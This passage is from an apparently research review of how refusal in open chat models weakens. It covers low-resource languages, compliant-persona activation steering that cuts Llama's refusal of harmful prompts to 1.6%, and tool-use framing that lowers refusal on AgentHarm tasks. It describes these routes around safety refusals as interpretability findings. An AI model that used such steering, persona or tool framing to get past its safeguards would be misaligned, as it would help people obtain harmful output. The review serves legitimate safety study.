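The refusal rates are based on GPT-4o mini's labels, which matched human labels on 92.5% of 600 low-resource replies. In 32 of the 45 disagreements, GPT-4o mini counted a refusal where the human annotators did not, so the true low-resource rates are probably somewhat lower.

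However, a reply that doesn't refuse isn't necessarily harmful, because the judge also counted garbled and irrelevant replies as non-refusals. Such replies can be common. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), 40% of 200 non-harmful answers in Chinese and Hindi from models with 3 to 14 billion parameters were genuine refusals, while 51.5% deflected the request because of its language or failed to give a usable answer.

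The steering results suggest that the models fail for different reasons. The classifier had missed 94% of the harmful prompts that Gemma still didn't refuse after adding the direction, but it had flagged 68% of those that Qwen didn't refuse. The amount added was the same for every language, so it may have been too small for some. Qwen may also be unable to write a clear refusal in some of these languages, in which case recognizing harmful prompts better wouldn't help.

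### The same test with harder harmless prompts

AdvBench and Alpaca prompts differ in much more than harmfulness, and many of those differences remain after translation. Balani and Panda (2026) therefore repeated the test in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* with the 450 prompts of XSTest, whose safe prompts resemble its unsafe ones. They trained a logistic probe on English last-token states and applied it to machine translations in nine languages. The table shows the mean AUROC over three languages in each group.

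| Languages | Qwen2.5 7B: AdvBench and Alpaca | Qwen2.5 7B: XSTest | Aya Expanse 8B: AdvBench and Alpaca | Aya Expanse 8B: XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| French, Spanish, Mandarin | 1.000 | 0.982 | 0.995 | 0.987 |
| Vietnamese, Arabic, Hindi | 1.000 | 0.958 | 0.998 | 0.978 |
| Swahili, Telugu, Amharic | 0.989 | 0.713 | 0.957 | 0.706 |

In the last group, the probe lost most of its ability to separate harmful from harmless prompts. Balani and Panda conclude that the representation of harm itself degrades in low-resource languages, which contradicts Aziz and colleagues' account.

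Their experiment shows more directly that an English probe stops transferring. The probe has thousands of weights but only 450 training prompts, and the foreign test prompts are translations of those prompts. It could do well in French partly by matching each prompt to its English original, and fail in Amharic because the match is weaker. A probe trained on Amharic prompts would show whether the model's Amharic states distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones.

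The two tests also used different layers, because Balani and Panda chose the best English layer for each prompt set. Of Qwen's 28 layers, they chose layer 13 for the easy set and layer 23 for XSTest. Representations that late in the network may be more specific to one language, as the earlier evidence from multilingual models suggests, and this could explain the drop. The explanation is less likely for Aya, where the drop was similar but the XSTest layer was 20 of 32.

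Poor translation probably explains only part of the drop. When Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English, the Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese versions matched the originals about equally well, yet AUROC in Qwen fell by 0.208 in Telugu, 0.039 in Arabic and 0.019 in Vietnamese. However, their measure compares characters, so it can miss changes in meaning, and XSTest depends on double meanings. If a translator takes "Python" in "Python process" to mean the snake, the safe prompt changes meaning even though most of its characters are the same after translation back into English.

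Aziz and colleagues also tested harmful prompts from MultiJail, which native speakers had translated, and their best Gemma classifier reached a balanced accuracy of 93.3%. The harmless prompts were still machine translations, so differences in translation style could have helped the classifier. There is good evidence that these models can still tell a plainly harmful request from an ordinary one in low-resource languages, but it is much less certain that they can tell it from a harmless request in similar words.

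### Where a compliant persona affects refusal

A persona is the character a model adopts in a conversation. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) studies how a compliant persona interacts with refusal in Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Zhong and Li computed a persona direction and a refusal direction from activations at the last prompt token. The persona direction is the difference in mean activations between compliant and evasive characters, and the refusal direction is the same difference between 450 AdvBench prompts and 450 Alpaca prompts.

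Steering towards the compliant persona lowered the refusal rate on 313 harmful prompts from 97.4% to 1.6% in Llama and from 69.0% to 31.9% in Qwen. Much of the output was useless rather than harmful. In Llama, 56% of the replies neither refused nor met the study's criteria for harm.

At layer 20, the cosine between the persona and refusal directions was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. Zhong and Li argue that the persona can't simply be cancelling the refusal signal, since the cosine would then be close to −1. But a long enough vector can have a large effect even when the cosine is small in magnitude, as with the chat vectors added to base models.

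To work out the causal order, they tried to restore refusal at different depths while keeping the persona steering on at layer 20. The table gives the resulting refusal rates.

| Attempt to restore refusal | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Add refusal direction at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Add refusal direction at layer 22 | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| Remove persona direction at layer 18 | 1.9% | 28.1% |
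| Remove persona direction at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Remove persona direction at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Remove persona direction at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Remove a random direction at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

Zhong and Li conclude that the model computes a refusal signal in earlier layers and that the persona determines, around layers 20 to 22, whether the signal reaches the reply.

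Two rows that seem to support this follow from the design. Removal at layer 18 comes before the steering at layer 20, so it has nothing to remove. Removal at layer 20 cancels the steering at once. If $v$ is the unit persona direction and the steering adds $\alpha v$ to a state $x$, removal leaves

$$(x + \alpha v) - \big[(x + \alpha v)\cdot v\big]\,v = x - (x \cdot v)\,v$$

which no longer depends on $\alpha$. Llama's 96.8% therefore shows mainly that the model refuses as usual once the change is undone.

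By layer 24, removing the persona direction restores only about half of Llama's refusals, probably because earlier blocks have already turned part of the persona signal into something else.

The failure at layer 14 is also ambiguous. A safety classifier flagged most of Llama's replies in that condition as harmful, but another judge gave them an average score of 0.01 for harmful information on a scale from 0 to 3. The steered model may have been refusing in odd language that the keyword test for refusals missed. In the replication described earlier, which used the same model, a rescaled refusal vector produced endless repetitions of "prohibited". Zhong and Li acknowledge that adding the refusal direction early may cause a separate kind of failure, and they base their claim on the removal tests.

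The experiments show that a change at layer 20 can override a refusal signal that forms earlier. They don't show that personas normally act at that depth, since the persona steering was applied only at that layer. They also don't measure whether the model still represents the request as harmful.

The role-play experiments by Chowdhury and colleagues are more useful for that. Under role-play, the difference between harmful and harmless requests largely remained at the words of the request but not at the template tokens. In the Llama and Qwen models, adding role-play also removed a system message, which could have contributed to the change. But Gemma 2 9B had no system message in either condition and showed the same pattern. Its harmful–harmless difference kept 95% of its length at the request and 25% at the template tokens.

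### Reading directions and intervention directions

*Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models* (Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) compares two channels, ordinary conversation and tool use. In tool use, the model writes a structured command to call a function, such as one that sends an email. The researchers work at the last position before the reply and use directions for two purposes.

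Researchers use a *reading direction* to measure what information a state contains. Here it is the difference between the mean states for harmful and harmless requests, and each request is scored with a direction fitted on other requests. Researchers shift states along an *intervention direction* during a run to see whether the model's behaviour changes. Here it is the difference between the states for harmful requests that the model refused and those for harmful requests that it carried out.

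Sadeghi and Becker's results suggested that the best direction for one purpose may not be the best for the other. The two directions also need different data. Most of the models refused almost every harmful request in conversation, so Rodríguez and colleagues could estimate a conversational refusal direction only for Ministral 3 8B and Llama 3.1 70B. Their main comparison therefore uses harm directions.

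They justify this by showing that the harm and refusal directions are closely aligned, with cosines at 76% to 97% of the highest value sampling noise would allow. This alignment also means their harm scores may partly measure the model's upcoming refusal.

### Why the channel averages have to come out

The prompt format changes the hidden states whatever the request is about. Let $t$ be the average difference between tool states and conversation states, and let $b$ be the difference between refused and accepted requests. Suppose that 100 harmful requests arrive through each channel and the model refuses 90 in conversation and 30 with tools. Tool requests then make up 25% of the refused group (30 of 120) and 87.5% of the accepted group (70 of 80). The difference in means across both channels is

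$$\delta = b - 0.625\,t$$

Rodríguez and colleagues found that the channel averages differ by more than the harmful and harmless averages do. A direction fitted this way could therefore mostly detect the prompt format.

Subtracting each channel's average from its states before taking the difference in means removes $t$. In this example, the difference becomes $0.625\,b$, which is shorter than $b$ but points the same way. If each channel had equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, $t$ would cancel out of a harm direction anyway, but it doesn't cancel out of a refusal direction because the model's behaviour determines how many requests from each channel are refused.

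The subtraction also removes any real difference between the channels in the average harm score, so researchers have to measure that difference on the original states.

### What changes when a request comes with tools

The study tests eight models from five families on harmful tasks from AgentHarm, a test set for models that use tools. The table gives refusal rates in conversation, when tools are visible but the model is told to answer in prose, and when it is told to use the tools. The last two columns are for the deepest layer measured. The first shows how well the conversational harm direction separates harmful from harmless requests in each channel, and the second gives that direction's cosine with the harm direction fitted to tool requests.

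| Model | Refused: conversation / tools visible / tools in use | AUROC: conversation / tools | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 97% / 79% / 54% | 0.943 / 0.896 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3 32B | 97% / 81% / 30% | 0.944 / 0.913 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94% / 55% / 10% | 0.947 / 0.809 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89% / 72% / 61% | 0.937 / 0.894 | 0.26 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 73% / 64% / 45% | 0.930 / 0.867 | 0.47 |
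| Gemma 4 12B | 94% / 87% / 78% | 0.911 / 0.825 | 0.25 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 95% / 86% / 67% | 0.917 / 0.879 | 0.22 |
| gpt-oss 20B | 100% / 89% / 79% | 0.811 / 0.758 | 0.71 |

Every model refused less often as soon as the tools were visible. Harmful and harmless prompts could still be told apart in the intermediate layers, though somewhat less clearly than in conversation. *Tool Specifications Matter* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.834 for a direction fitted to agent inputs and 0.740 for one fitted to chat and then applied to agent inputs.

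In the seven models other than gpt-oss, 81% to 100% of the requests had a lower harm score with tools. The states moved about as far along random directions as along the harm direction, so the lower scores don't by themselves show weaker recognition of harm. Relative to the spread of the states, the shift along the harm direction ranked between the 26th and 60th percentiles of shifts along 400 random directions.

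Rodríguez and colleagues then compared conversational and tool-use requests with equal harm scores. Models refused more of the conversational requests, especially at the lowest scores, and started refusing tool-use requests only at a higher score. The general drop in scores with tools doesn't explain this gap, because a tool-use request with the same score as a conversational one should, if anything, be more harmful.

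However, the way the study measures refusal may exaggerate the gap. A language model judged the conversational replies, while in the tool condition a program checked whether the model had called the relevant function. In conversation, models often decline a task because they have no tools to carry it out. When the study's categories are added together, models declined 30% to 82% of the *harmless* requests in conversation. For harmful requests, at most about 5% of replies cited missing tools as the only reason, but the Llama models usually gave no reason.

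Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) seem to reach a different conclusion from a similar comparison in *Behavior Beyond Text*. In five models, 10% to 52% of the harmful requests refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call. The signal along what they call the refusal direction was weaker in four of the models when tools were available. In all five, a weaker signal predicted unsafe calls, with an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.86.

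Their refusal direction is the difference between the model's representations of harmful and harmless chat prompts just before the reply. Rodríguez and colleagues call this a harm direction. The two sets of results are compatible because the average score can fall while harmful requests still rank above harmless ones.

Gupta and colleagues also restored the signal to its chat level. This prevented 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four models and 90% in Gemma 3 27B, mostly because the model stopped calling tools. At least 80% of the calls the models still made were unsafe. The weaker signal therefore seems to be one cause of the failures, but not the main one in most of these models.

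### Lost recognition or recognition without refusal

An AUROC for all harmful requests doesn't directly answer this question, because it includes the requests that the model refused. If a model recognises only those, their high scores can hide a complete failure on the others. Let $f$ be the share of harmful requests refused and $A$ the overall AUROC. Since $A$ is an average over harmful requests, and the refused ones can contribute at most 1 each, the AUROC for unrefused requests is at least

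$$\frac{A - f}{1 - f}$$

The table applies this formula to the direction fitted and tested on tool requests, and to low-resource languages with an assumed AUROC of 0.85.

| Model and setting | Refused | Overall AUROC | Minimum for unrefused requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, tools | 9.6% | 0.892 | 0.88 |
| Qwen3 32B, tools | 29.5% | 0.921 | 0.89 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, tools | 60.7% | 0.887 | 0.71 |
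| Gemma 4 12B, tools | 78.0% | 0.890 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, low-resource languages | 28.8% | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 2 9B, low-resource languages | 70.3% | 0.85 | 0.49 |

For Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 32B with tools, most of the harmful requests that weren't refused must still have been distinguishable from harmless ones. Refusal can't account for the separation in Llama, because the model refused so few requests. For the two Gemma models, the same figures are compatible with none of the unrefused requests being distinguishable. The true share may be much higher, but finding out would require separate scores for those requests.

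The evidence that models can recognise a harmful request without refusing it is therefore strongest for tool use, at least in some models. The role-play evidence also supports this, and is more direct because Chowdhury and colleagues separately analysed the requests that models stopped refusing. Zhong and Li's persona steering shows that a late change in the model's internal states can remove refusal. By construction, this change leaves the earlier representation of harm intact. The evidence is least clear for low-resource languages. The states retain enough information for a recalibrated classifier to catch many plainly harmful requests, but lower scores, more refusals of harmless prompts and the XSTest results suggest that recognition has weakened as well.
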